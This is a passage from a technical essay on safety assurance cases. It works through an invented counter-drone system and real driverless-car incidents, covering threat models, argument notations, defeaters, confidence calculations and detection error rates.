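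The cart's developers had addressed security only in a preliminary way, which is understandable for a research vehicle. Other gaps probably affect commercial products too. Security policies were set for individual projects rather than across the institutions running them, and the team had open questions about where training data and open-source software came from and how to combine the assurance of bought-in parts. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that the industry needs more people trained in joint analysis, because so many decisions depend on expert judgement. They recommend starting the analysis during development and repeating it whenever a safety-related component changes or new threats emerge. They carried out only one of the seven steps in their recommended risk assessment on the cart, so the study gives stronger evidence of the gaps than of the method's ability to close them.

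### Writing a threat model

Whether lens tampering deserves attention depends on who might do it. The TIGARS team assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge, because anyone can buy a car that is on sale and practise on it. For the invented power station, a threat model might read:

> This analysis covers protesters with shop-bought drones who know only what they can see from the fence. It also covers an organised group with six months to prepare, several modified drones and detailed knowledge of the system, but no access to the site, and one maintenance contractor who can alter the software. It excludes military attack, for which the station relies on the armed forces. The security manager reviews the analysis every six months and after any incident.

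It is cautious to assume that the organised group has detailed knowledge, since manuals leak and former employees talk. If the threat model left out the contractor, the engineers could treat the software as trustworthy, and a reviewer should ask why they trust it. The exclusion also needs a reason, because the main claim is that the system will detect 95% of the hostile aircraft described in the threat model, and an owner could improve that figure by removing the most capable opponents from the model.

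The analysts then consider what these people could do. It helps to pair each kind of threat with an accident that has much the same effect, because one safeguard may deal with both.

| Threat | Example at the power station | Similar accident |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived sensors | A hostile drone imitates a delivery drone | A new delivery drone happens to resemble a hostile one |
| Compromised software or data | Someone alters the images used for training | Someone mislabels the images by mistake |
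| Jammed or forged communications | A false message reports a flight that doesn't exist, or imitates an operator's override | Interference garbles a real message |
| Physical obstruction | Someone covers a camera | Snow covers it |
| Exploited caution | A hostile drone stays close to harmless aircraft so that the system holds fire | A hostile drone arrives during an air show |

Snow can cover a camera whether or not a drone is coming, but a person who covers one probably has a drone ready. Sending someone out with a brush might be enough for snow but could take too long during an attack. Exploited caution is a different problem because the attacker doesn't have to break anything, and adding more caution makes the attack easier.

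### Three rows for the power station

| Unsafe action | How it could happen by chance | How an adversary could bring it about | What the design must ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system fires when the aircraft is a medical helicopter | The helicopter's identification signal fails and the radar track resembles a large drone's | Someone interferes with identification signals so that the helicopter looks hostile | The system fires only if a second, independent source confirms the target |
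| The system fires too late, when a hostile drone is over the market square | Haze slows the camera's confirmation | The attacker sends the drone over the town, where any shot endangers people | The system fires only where wreckage would land on empty ground |
| The system holds fire when a hostile drone is heading for the transformers | Low sun dazzles the camera and the runtime monitor forces the fallback | The attacker confuses a sensor to force the fallback | Holding fire sets off other protection that doesn't depend on that sensor |

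An analyst who thought of holding fire as the safe state would never have written the row about the transformers. But firing anyway would sometimes mean shooting at helicopters, so the station needs protection that doesn't involve shooting, such as barriers around the transformers and an alarm that sends staff to shelter. Holding fire is then only as safe as the barriers and the alarm make it, so the assurance case needs evidence that both work.

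The table also shows that requiring two sources to agree conflicts with being able to fire on hostile aircraft. If the second source also recognises 95% of hostile aircraft, and the sources' misses are independent, both will recognise the same hostile aircraft only about 90% of the time. The system would be unable to fire on about two hostile aircraft a year instead of one. The main claim could still be true, because it covers only detection. An attacker could also prevent a shot by disturbing just one source.

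The rule about empty ground has a similar drawback, because a drone that stays over houses can get closer to the station. Engineers can estimate how many people each option would endanger, but the decision is up to whoever accepts the risk.

### Why an attack has no stable frequency

A real analysis might have hundreds of rows, which analysts usually rank by combining the likelihood of each event with its severity. *Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Rahim, Ali and Barabady, 2025) does this for attacks and ordinary failures in a single table. It rates attacks on camera inputs as highly likely and a dirty lidar as moderately likely. It rates the jamming of messages between vehicles as unlikely because the evidence for it is of lower quality. A lack of reports of dirty lidars after years of driving would be reassuring, but a lack of reports of jamming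 may only mean that nobody has had a reason to try it.

Ranking attacks by likelihood can also change which attack an adversary chooses. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because he expects strong defences, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He picks the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely don't happen.

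Fixing a weakness has a similar effect. Suppose ten of the 20 hostile aircraft a year approach the power station over the river, where the system misses 8% of them, and ten approach over the town, where it misses 2%. The average is again 5%, or one missed aircraft a year. The engineers then fix the river side completely. Based on last year's routes, they would expect the system to miss 0.2 aircraft a year. But if the adversaries notice and all switch to the town, it misses 0.4, and 20 hostile aircraft a year cross the town instead of ten. The station is still safer than it was, but people in the town may be worse off.

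Some analysts defend the use of probabilities for attacks. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* that such methods have informed government decisions for more than 30 years. In an earlier paper, which Brown and Cox quote, Ezell's group argued that all probabilities, whether for attacks or natural disasters, depend on what we currently know. That is true, but an attacker may know something that we don't.

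Brown and Cox use two possible attacks to show that the better defence depends on what the attacker can learn. Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. An attacker who can't find out in advance which attack will work will choose B. Protecting B's target heavily then saves 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the defences saves 480,000. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, splitting the defences saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting B's target heavily still saves 540,000.

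The example is artificial, but it refutes the general idea that one can rank defences by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) had already criticised this formula.

### Rating the difficulty, or assuming the attack

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, avoids the problem by rating how hard an attack would be. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes four grades of feasibility, from high for an attack that takes little effort to very low for one that takes a great deal. Effort can include time, expertise and equipment, and it is easier to estimate than intent because engineers can attempt the attack themselves. But the effort required can drop suddenly if somebody publishes a tool that does the difficult part, and *PSP Framework* (2023) warns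 that the standard's static model can lead to mistaken ratings. A difficulty rating also doesn't account for the attacker's motivation, and a determined group may be willing to work on an attack for six months.

Another option, used in STPA, is to assume that the attack occurs and ask what happens next, so analysts don't have to guess an adversary's plans. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, and they don't let analysts drop an unsafe command from the list just because a safeguard exists. The drawback is that every command on the list looks urgent, and an owner with a limited budget still has to choose which to address first.

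The two approaches work better together. In the TIGARS risk assessment, analysts rank attack scenarios by the capabilities they require and the harm they could do. Brown and Cox would also hedge by choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad across everything the attacker might know. For the power station, it seems reasonable to use frequencies for accidents and to assume that everyone in the threat model will try whatever they can. Difficulty ratings then help analysts judge what each of them can do, and the rows are ordered by severity.

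The limit of one harmless aircraft in ten years is still a problem because it is itself a frequency, and the adversary decides how many attempts to make. If a trick makes the system fire on a harmless aircraft one time in a hundred, a hundred attempts will on average use up the ten-year allowance. Reducing the success rate isn't enough unless something also limits the attempts. For example, after the first suspicious incident, the system could require a person's approval to fire until someone has investigated.

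## Building the argument

Once engineers know how a system could cause harm, they have to connect each safeguard to the main claim and to evidence. They usually diagram these connections in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came from the University of York in the 1990s. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) came from Adelard, a London company with links to City University.

### The same argument in two notations

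The main claim for the power station applies only when visibility is at least two kilometres, so the engineers have to show that the counter-drone system holds fire in fog. Here is that argument in both notations, with invented evidence.

| | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineers want to show | Goal: The system holds fire when visibility is below two kilometres | Claim: The same |
| Reasoning | Strategy: Argue over measuring the visibility and acting on the measurement | Argument: The system can't fire in fog if its sensor reports every fog and each report locks the weapon |
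| Condition for the reasoning to work | Assumption: Fog is no thicker along the line of fire than at the sensor | Side-warrant: The same |
| First part | Goal: The sensor reports every fog | Subclaim: The same |
| Support for it | Solution: A year of readings, compared with an airport's instruments | Evidence: The same |
| Second part | Goal: Each report of fog locks the weapon | Subclaim: The same |
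| Support for it | Solution: 1,000 bench tests of the runtime monitor | Evidence: The same |

GSN and CAE differ mainly in the reasoning they record. A GSN strategy typically states how the writer divided the goal, whereas a CAE argument explains why the parts are enough. GSN also has a justification element, but both it and the strategy are optional. Rushby warns that when writers omit them, readers supply the missing reasoning themselves, and may each supply something different.

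GSN also has "context" boxes, whose meaning is disputed. A box marked "control system definition" and attached to a claim that the control system is safe could be just a definition of the term. It could also be a claim that the installed system matches the definition, which would need evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) still describes the meaning of GSN diagrams as largely informal.

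Either notation will do if the writers spell out their reasoning. In this example, they should worry most about the assumption, because fog often forms over rivers and a rooftop sensor may be above the fog.

### The York methods

Engineers can start from a pattern, which is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of their own system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide patterns for a whole autonomous system. The work has eight stages, and in each one the engineers finish by filling in a pattern:

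1. Define what the system may do by itself, where, and in which situations.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, including those that result from the system's own decisions.
3. Specify a safe way of operating, such as never firing over houses.
4. Turn this into safety requirements.
5. Justify the design against the requirements.
6. Find failures in the design that could cause harm, and deal with them.
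7. Show that the system stays safe when it is outside its operating conditions.
8. Verify the finished system.

The fog argument belongs to stage 7, where the engineers have to show that the system detects the limits of its operating conditions, leaves and re-enters those conditions safely, and has a way to keep risk low while outside them.

SACE covers only work done before a single system enters service, so it would not be enough for a group of cooperating drones. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. None of the titles of the 31 activities in its stages mentions security or attack, so an engineer working down the list gets no prompt to think about an adversary. Stage 7 may be the easiest place to add such a prompt, since an attacker could create "fog" by lighting a smoky fire upwind.

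SACE leaves machine-learned components to a companion method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), an AMLAS argument concentrates on justifying the training and test data, the safety requirements and the performance measures. For the power station's classifier, the engineers would argue that the images include enough gliders, helicopters and hazy days. This outline doesn't cover hostile action. Representative data help the classifier handle ordinary variety, but an attacker will try to create cases that the data don't represent. The engineers would need to add claims that nobody has tampered with the images and that the classifier can cope with deliberate disguise.

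The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument joins these methods to ethical and social claims. "Balanced" means weighing safety against values such as privacy and fairness. At the power station, a second camera might prevent mistaken shots but also film people's back gardens, and the owner would have to justify the filming to those people. "Integrated" means that ethical, social and technical claims inform one another. "Grounded" means that the engineers keep using established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

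Habli and colleagues' full argument has four parts: an ethics argument, a system argument based on SACE, an AMLAS argument for models with a specific purpose, and an argument for general-purpose models such as chatbots. In their outline, only the last includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A drone classifier has a specific purpose, so its argument would not include red teaming, although it faces more determined adversaries than most chatbots do. By contrast, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) requires the safety case for a driverless car to discuss any cybersecurity that affects safety.

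### The argument for the power station

Suppose the owner has added the missing limit on injuries from falling wreckage to the main claim. Five claims could support the revised main claim, each backed by more specific ones.

| Claim | More specific claims | Evidence | One defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: the system tells hostile aircraft from harmless ones | It detects 95% of hostile aircraft; it mislabels at most 0.5% of harmless ones; a second sensor wrongly confirms at most one in 25 of these false alarms | Trial flights; a year of recorded traffic | The trial drones were slower than those an attacker might use |
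| Safe firing geometry: shots don't hurt people on the ground or in other aircraft | Wreckage lands on empty ground; nothing harmless is behind the target | Drop tests in wind; a map of permitted firing directions | A field marked as empty fills up on fair days |
| Override: the operator can stop a wrong shot | The operator has time to decide; the operator misses at most one in 20 wrong shots; a veto always stops the weapon | Timed exercises with unannounced false alarms; tests of the veto circuit | The operator sees the same picture that misled the second sensor |
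| Resistance to attack: nobody in the threat model can make the other four claims false | Nobody can alter the software unnoticed; forged signals can't cause a shot | Attempted break-ins and trial attacks by an outside team | The contractor who installs updates also checks them |
| Fallback: holding fire leaves the station protected | The runtime monitor forces the fallback at every limit; the barriers and alarm work without the sensors | Monitor tests; barrier tests; staff drills | Jamming that blinds the radar also silences a wireless alarm |

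The error rates allowed for the second sensor and the operator come from the limit on false engagements. The system raises about 500 false alarms in ten years. If the second sensor wrongly confirms one in 25, 20 remain, and an operator who misses one in 20 lets one through. But this calculation holds only if the operator's mistakes are independent of the sensor's. If both rely on the same misleading picture, the operator might approve all 20 shots.

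The writers also have to argue that the five claims are enough. Rushby points out that showing an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe. For the power station, the engineers could take every unsafe command from the hazard analysis and check that one of the five claims deals with it.

Giving attack its own row makes it easy for a security specialist to review, but the people writing the other rows may then assume there are no adversaries. The claim in the attack row is therefore about the other four, so if the outside team finds a way to fool the camera, the engineers also have to reopen the claim about discrimination.

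### Recording and answering defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter way of writing and checking such arguments in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They limit writers to a small set of argument steps, each with conditions for using it properly. Writers also record defeaters, or objections to the argument, and their answers in the case, so a reviewer can see which ones they considered.

The engineers have three ways to deal with the defeater about the operator's picture. They could refute it by showing that operators veto wrong shots even when the picture is misleading. They could change the design, for instance by giving the operator a separate camera. Or they could accept it as a residual doubt, if they can show that the remaining risk is negligible. If a doubt is significant and none of these options works, the case fails, as Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence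 in frontier AI safety cases*.

Residual doubts can add up. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) suggest that ten minor warnings from a software-checking tool might be acceptable when a hundred would not. If the system faces an adversary, it also matters who can trigger the problem behind a doubt, because an attacker may be able to create conditions that would rarely occur by chance.

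Defeaters are only useful if people record them properly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for doing so, such as noting who found the defeater and what would make someone look at it again. They turned the criteria into a card with six questions. A card for the power station might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The operator may approve a wrong shot, because the screen shows the picture that misled the second sensor |
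| Why? | The limit on false engagements depends on the two making independent mistakes |
| Who? | A specialist in human error, watching an exercise |
| When? | In low sun, or when someone disguises an aircraft |
| Where? | The second sensor and the operator's screen |
| How? | Add a separate camera and repeat the exercise; haze could still mislead both cameras |

The card would also carry a version number, a date and a status, here "open".

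Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems, a small drone and a set of DNA molecules that performs logic. The drone has to detect and avoid other aircraft, and its safety argument assumed that combining sensors makes detection more reliable. Filling in the card showed that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors instead. The card for the DNA system revealed unrecorded assumptions about reaction rates. The team also noticed that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work," which is too vague to use.

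A completed card can still contain gaps. The drone card states that evasive manoeuvres were more than 1.5 seconds late and that this broke a two-second limit, but doesn't explain how. Its remedy keeps the camera from pointing near the sun, which does nothing about bad calibration. A reviewer can at least see these problems on the card. But the cards' designers filled in both examples themselves and left user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether cards help ordinary teams find more flaws.

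They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many trivial defeaters and leaves out the serious ones. The number of answered defeaters is therefore a poor measure of confidence. Some researchers have proposed using it as a score, written 18|20 when 18 of 20 defeaters have been answered. Rushby points out that anyone can raise such a score by adding similar defeaters that are easy to answer.

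### Whether confidence can be calculated

Suppose the reviewers are 95% confident in each of the claims about discrimination, firing geometry, override and fallback. (This example leaves out attack for now because it affects all four.) How confident should they be that all four are true?

If the four claims are independent, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. Without independence, only 80% is guaranteed, because in the worst case no two claims are ever false together, and their 5% chances of being false add up to 20%. The chance could be as high as 95% if the claims are always false together, perhaps because all four rest on the same trials.

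These percentages are degrees of belief that a claim is true, and are separate from the failure rate the claim states. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two by taking a weighted average of the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the reviewers are 95% confident that the operator and the second sensor make independent mistakes. The system fires on one harmless aircraft in ten years if they are right, and on 20 if they are wrong. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95, nearly twice the limit. A small doubt can contribute more risk than the known errors do, so the owner needs either stronger evidence or a design that does much better than the limit.

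Both ways of combining claims become very pessimistic in a large case. With 100 claims, each held with 99% confidence, multiplying gives 37% and adding up the doubts gives a guarantee of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these calculations but now do so only in some circumstances. Their new method depends on how the parts of an argument fit together:

- If two kinds of evidence support the same claim independently, they multiply the doubts. Confidence of 95% from testing and 90% from analysing the code leaves a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.
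- If each part covers different circumstances, they take an average weighted by the share of the risk. With 90% confidence for 60% of the risk, 95% for 30% and 80% for the last 10%, the result is 90.5%.
- If each part depends on the one before, they multiply. Barrett and colleagues considered whether a company would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. They were 48% confident that it would detect new attacks in time, 81% that it would then update its safety case, and 56% that it would then take the system offline, which gives about 22%.

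Using the wrong rule changes the result a lot. For the power station's four claims, averaging would give 95% and multiplying the doubts would give 99.999%. Both are wrong here because all four claims have to be true. A system that drops wreckage on a market is unsafe even if it recognises helicopters very well.

An adversary who can bring about the circumstances in which confidence is only 80% may also lower the weighted average. Those circumstances could then account for most of the risk instead of 10%, which would bring the overall figure down towards 80%.

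The method can also make extra evidence look harmful. In the example with testing and code analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose only 90% confidence that the two are independent enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The 89.5% is defensible as a cautious minimum, but an owner who took it literally would discard the code analysis.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, object to such calculations more generally. They examined 12 methods, which their inventors had typically illustrated with an example that gave a plausible result, and found variations on the examples that gave implausible results. In one method, lowering confidence in the completeness of the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.01% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. In another test, they averaged the confidence in two claims, 95%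 and 50%, and got 72.5%. Splitting the first claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, so the reviewers would already have rejected a case with a hopeless list of hazards. Their formula would also have given it a confidence close to zero. This answers the first example well, although it relies mostly on the reviewers' judgement. They call the second example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign is weaker evidence than the whole and deserves a lower figure. That's true, but the formula doesn't require an assessor to lower the figure, and a company seeking approval has a reason not to. Graydon and Holloway wanted further validation before anyone relies on such numbers to approve a critical system. A method that avoids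 their counterexamples still lacks that validation, because nobody has shown that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

People can also misuse words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, however, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby cite both cases and conclude that using numbers can either improve judgement or suppress it.

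Practitioners haven't been enthusiastic about quantitative confidence assessment, partly because of the work involved. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated the effort for three methods. Certus took less effort on average than the other two, though it had the most complex decisions in the worst case.

These calculations are probably most useful for finding where more evidence would help. In one exercise with made-up figures, Bloomfield and Rushby modelled how testing, a specification and the correctness of software depend on one another. Faulty software had a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the method for judging the results was itself unreliable. Requiring a check on the specification before testing reduced the chance to 13%. The exact figures mean little, but the exercise drew attention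 to a weak point that more tests would not have fixed. At the power station, the equivalent might be the people who decide which of the recorded aircraft were harmless, and the owner should check their work before paying for another year of recordings.

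## Showing that the system can tell targets and hazards from people

Engineers can calculate an error rate only if they know the right answers. When a small drone approaches the power station, the counter-drone system has to detect it, classify it as a drone rather than a gull, judge whether its pilot is an attacker or a photographer, and decide whether it may fire. A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence that the system will do well on the others, and only some of the tasks have right answers that engineers can look up.

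| Task | At the power station | For a driverless car | Is there a known answer to compare with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is flying over the river | Something is in the road | Yes, because engineers can put it there themselves |
| Classification | It is a small drone | It is a child | Usually, though people who label recordings make mistakes with distant or blurred objects |
| Status or intent | The pilot means to attack | She is about to run after a ball | In a staged trial, yes; in real traffic, often nobody finds out |
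| Permission to act | The system may fire | The car may drive past | For fixed rules, such as a map of firing directions, yes; for weighing one harm against another, only the opinion of qualified people, who may disagree |

In the invented example, the 95% and the 0.5% are about intent, because the same model of drone can carry a camera or a bomb. A trial can show that the system recognises 95% of drones flown the way the engineers expect an attacker to fly, but the assurance case must also justify that expectation. The recordings of harmless traffic also depend on judgements about intent. If a drone circled the station twice in March and left, somebody had to decide whether to label it a hobbyist or a scout, and the false-alarm rate depends on that label.

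### Missed detections, false alarms and the threshold

A detector usually gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and engineers choose a threshold above which the system treats the object as real. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more of what it is looking for.

Changing the threshold can greatly change how many people a detector misses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors on about 195,000 people photographed in 31 European cities. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the share of people missed from 1.2% to 10.8% for Cascade R-CNN, and from 7% to 61% for ALFNet. A developer could therefore report an excellent miss rate from one threshold and an excellent false-alarm rate from another, although the system can't achieve both at the same threshold. A reviewer needs both rates at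 the threshold the system will use in service.

The best threshold depends on the harm each mistake could cause. A car that brakes for a shadow annoys its passengers and may get hit from behind, but that is usually better than failing to brake for a person. At the power station, either mistake could kill someone.

### Why most alarms are false

Each year the system detects 19 of the 20 hostile aircraft and raises about 50 false alarms over the 9,980 harmless ones, so only about 28% of its 69 alarms are real. An operator who hears an alarm should therefore expect it to be false, even though the system is right about 99.5% of harmless aircraft. Harmless aircraft outnumber hostile ones 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than real ones.

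The 28% would change if the mix of traffic changed, even if the system stayed the same. With only two hostile aircraft a year, fewer than 4% of alarms would be real. On a test range where the engineers fly 100 hostile drones and 100 harmless ones, the same system would raise 95 real alarms and an average of 0.5 false ones. A brochure could truthfully state that more than 99% of alarms in the trial were real, but the town could not use that figure to judge how many of its own alarms would be.

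Overall accuracy is just as misleading. The system labels about 99.5% of all aircraft correctly. A system that labelled everything harmless would get 99.8%.

The owner's limit allows the system to fire on at most one of the roughly 99,800 harmless aircraft that pass in ten years. If the system fired on every aircraft it labelled hostile, meeting that limit would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, which is 500 times lower than the current rate. Raising the threshold probably wouldn't achieve that. If a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.05% and the detection rate to 80%, the system would still raise about 50 false alarms in ten years, and it would miss four hostile aircraft a year instead of one.

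The second sensor and the operator are meant to supply the missing factor of 500, but they do so only if their mistakes are independent.

### Who gets missed, and in what conditions

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 100 of the 9,980 harmless aircraft are medical helicopters, and the system labels ten of them hostile. Its error rate for these helicopters is 10%, but if it makes only 40 mistakes with the other aircraft, the overall rate is still 0.5%.

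*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found gaps like this in pedestrian detection. The researchers labelled people in street photographs by age, gender and skin tone, then ran eight detectors on the photographs. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The overall gaps by gender and skin tone were about one point or less, although the detectors missed women noticeably more often than men at night. The skin-tone result rests on much less evidence than the age result (about 3,500 labels against 20,000), because the European datasets contained too few dark-skinned people to compare.

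Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors also did worse with people who had their legs together or their arms straight, and with people seen from the side, as a driver sees someone crossing the road. Hiding a person's ankles, as a parked car might, raised the miss rate by about 9 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and about 31 for ALFNet, with the threshold at 0.5. These research detectors used single photographs. A commercial driverless car has many frames and several kinds of sensor, so its miss rates should be much lower, but its maker should have to show that these same people aren't the ones it misses most often.

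Tests of complete cars have also produced surprises. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, describes driving three ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking at a dummy at 25 miles per hour in the dark. When the dummy wore reflective strips like a road worker's, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one. The strips are meant to help human drivers recognise a moving person, and IIHS doesn't know why the two systems failed when the dummy wore them. These were driver aids on 2023 models, but a driverless car's safety case could easily contain the assumption that conspicuous people are easy to detect.

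The effect of bad weather on detection is hard to study. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports a small experiment with a camera in December rain. Pedestrian detection fell from 100% to 8.3%, and blowing air to counter the rain raised it only to 41.6%. One rainy session can show that a problem exists, but it is weak evidence of how large the problem usually is.

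Larger datasets can also mislead. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that five lidar-based detectors got better at finding cars as the snow got heavier. Filtering the snowflakes out of the more severe of their two datasets raised the scores by almost 7% on average, so falling snow does interfere. But the cars in the heavy-snow recordings also returned more laser points, which more than offset the interference, possibly because a layer of snow makes a car bigger and less shiny. An engineer who had only compared the results for light and heavy snow would have concluded that snow improves safety. Yang and Bos tested only cars, and pedestrians are unlikely to stand still long enough for snow to build up on them and have the same effect.

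Weather labels can be crude, too. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) counts a scene in a widely used driving dataset as rainy if its description includes the word "rain". The label doesn't distinguish light rain from heavy rain, or rain from merely wet conditions.

Results also need to be broken down by distance. *SAMFusion* (2025), which combines several types of sensor, beat rival methods at detecting pedestrians by up to 35% in daylight at 50 to 80 metres, but by about 11% at middle distances. Tests that stopped at 50 metres would have missed most of the difference. These figures don't transfer to a system that looks for drones. The system's owner would have to run equivalent tests with gliders, helicopters and haze.

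### A pedestrian the software lost

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, later filed two investigations with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). One was a law firm's inquiry into how the company had dealt with officials, and the other was a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) used both to reconstruct the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

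The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. She crossed its lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi's software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either would get in the taxi's way. It then lost track of her on and off. She landed in front of the taxi 0.78 seconds before impact, just enough time for the taxi to avoid her if it had braked immediately. The software sent a brake command about half a second later, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

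Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, whereas Koopman stresses that the taxi could have. Both can be right, since a person takes more than a second to react and a computer can react faster. This part of the crash would refute a claim that the car avoids every collision it physically can, but not a claim that it is as good as a careful human.

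The taxi's next actions fall short even when compared with a human driver's. It stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later it drove off with the woman underneath. The software had her position wrong and classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over, as programmed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified them. The taxi eventually stopped because one of its wheels was slipping, and it might otherwise have gone on for 100 feet.

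Exponent found that the classifier's lapses did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Even with a better classifier, the taxi could still have pulled over with the woman underneath if the software had misjudged where she was. Koopman's description of a "vanishing pedestrian" suggests a more useful requirement: if a person disappears from view close to the car, the software should assume they are still there until it has evidence otherwise. Pulling over was also the taxi's fallback, and nobody had made sure that it was safe with someone under the wheels.

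California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October and accused it of not disclosing the dragging. The law firm found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but their internet connections kept failing and they did not mention the dragging aloud. It found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records that the recall covered 950 vehicles and that the company said its new software would have kept the taxi still. NHTSA also looked at 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of them collisions. The company had shut down its taxi business by the time NHTSA closed the investigation, so the new software has little track record.

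### Cars that stopped for the school bus and then passed it

American drivers have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025) describes a taxi that steered around a stopped bus, close to children getting off.

Waymo's cars had generally detected the school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they stopped, or began to, and then set off again too soon. Waymo had designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, a category that includes school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and some then calculated that they were in the bus's way and should move. The error was in predicting what the bus would do and determining what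 the car was allowed to do, so a test of whether the software could recognise a school bus would not have found it.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Austin's school district reported a 20th citation on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January.

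One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, explains that the car stopped and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Asking for help was a sensible response to uncertainty, but it was only as good as the answer. (Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus.)

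In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

No car hit anyone in the incidents covered by the recall, and the failures may well have been rare. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. At 2,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations it linked to the fault over seven weeks come to fewer than one per thousand encounters, though the true rate could be higher because police can only cite violations that somebody recorded. When reporters asked about the buses, Waymo pointed to its fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That record is relevant to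 whether the cars should be on the road at all, but a claim about school buses needs its own evidence.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of a weapon

For a weapon used in armed conflict, three rules in Additional Protocol I determine whether an attack is lawful. They leave much more to judgement than the rule about school buses, which a car's maker can look up.

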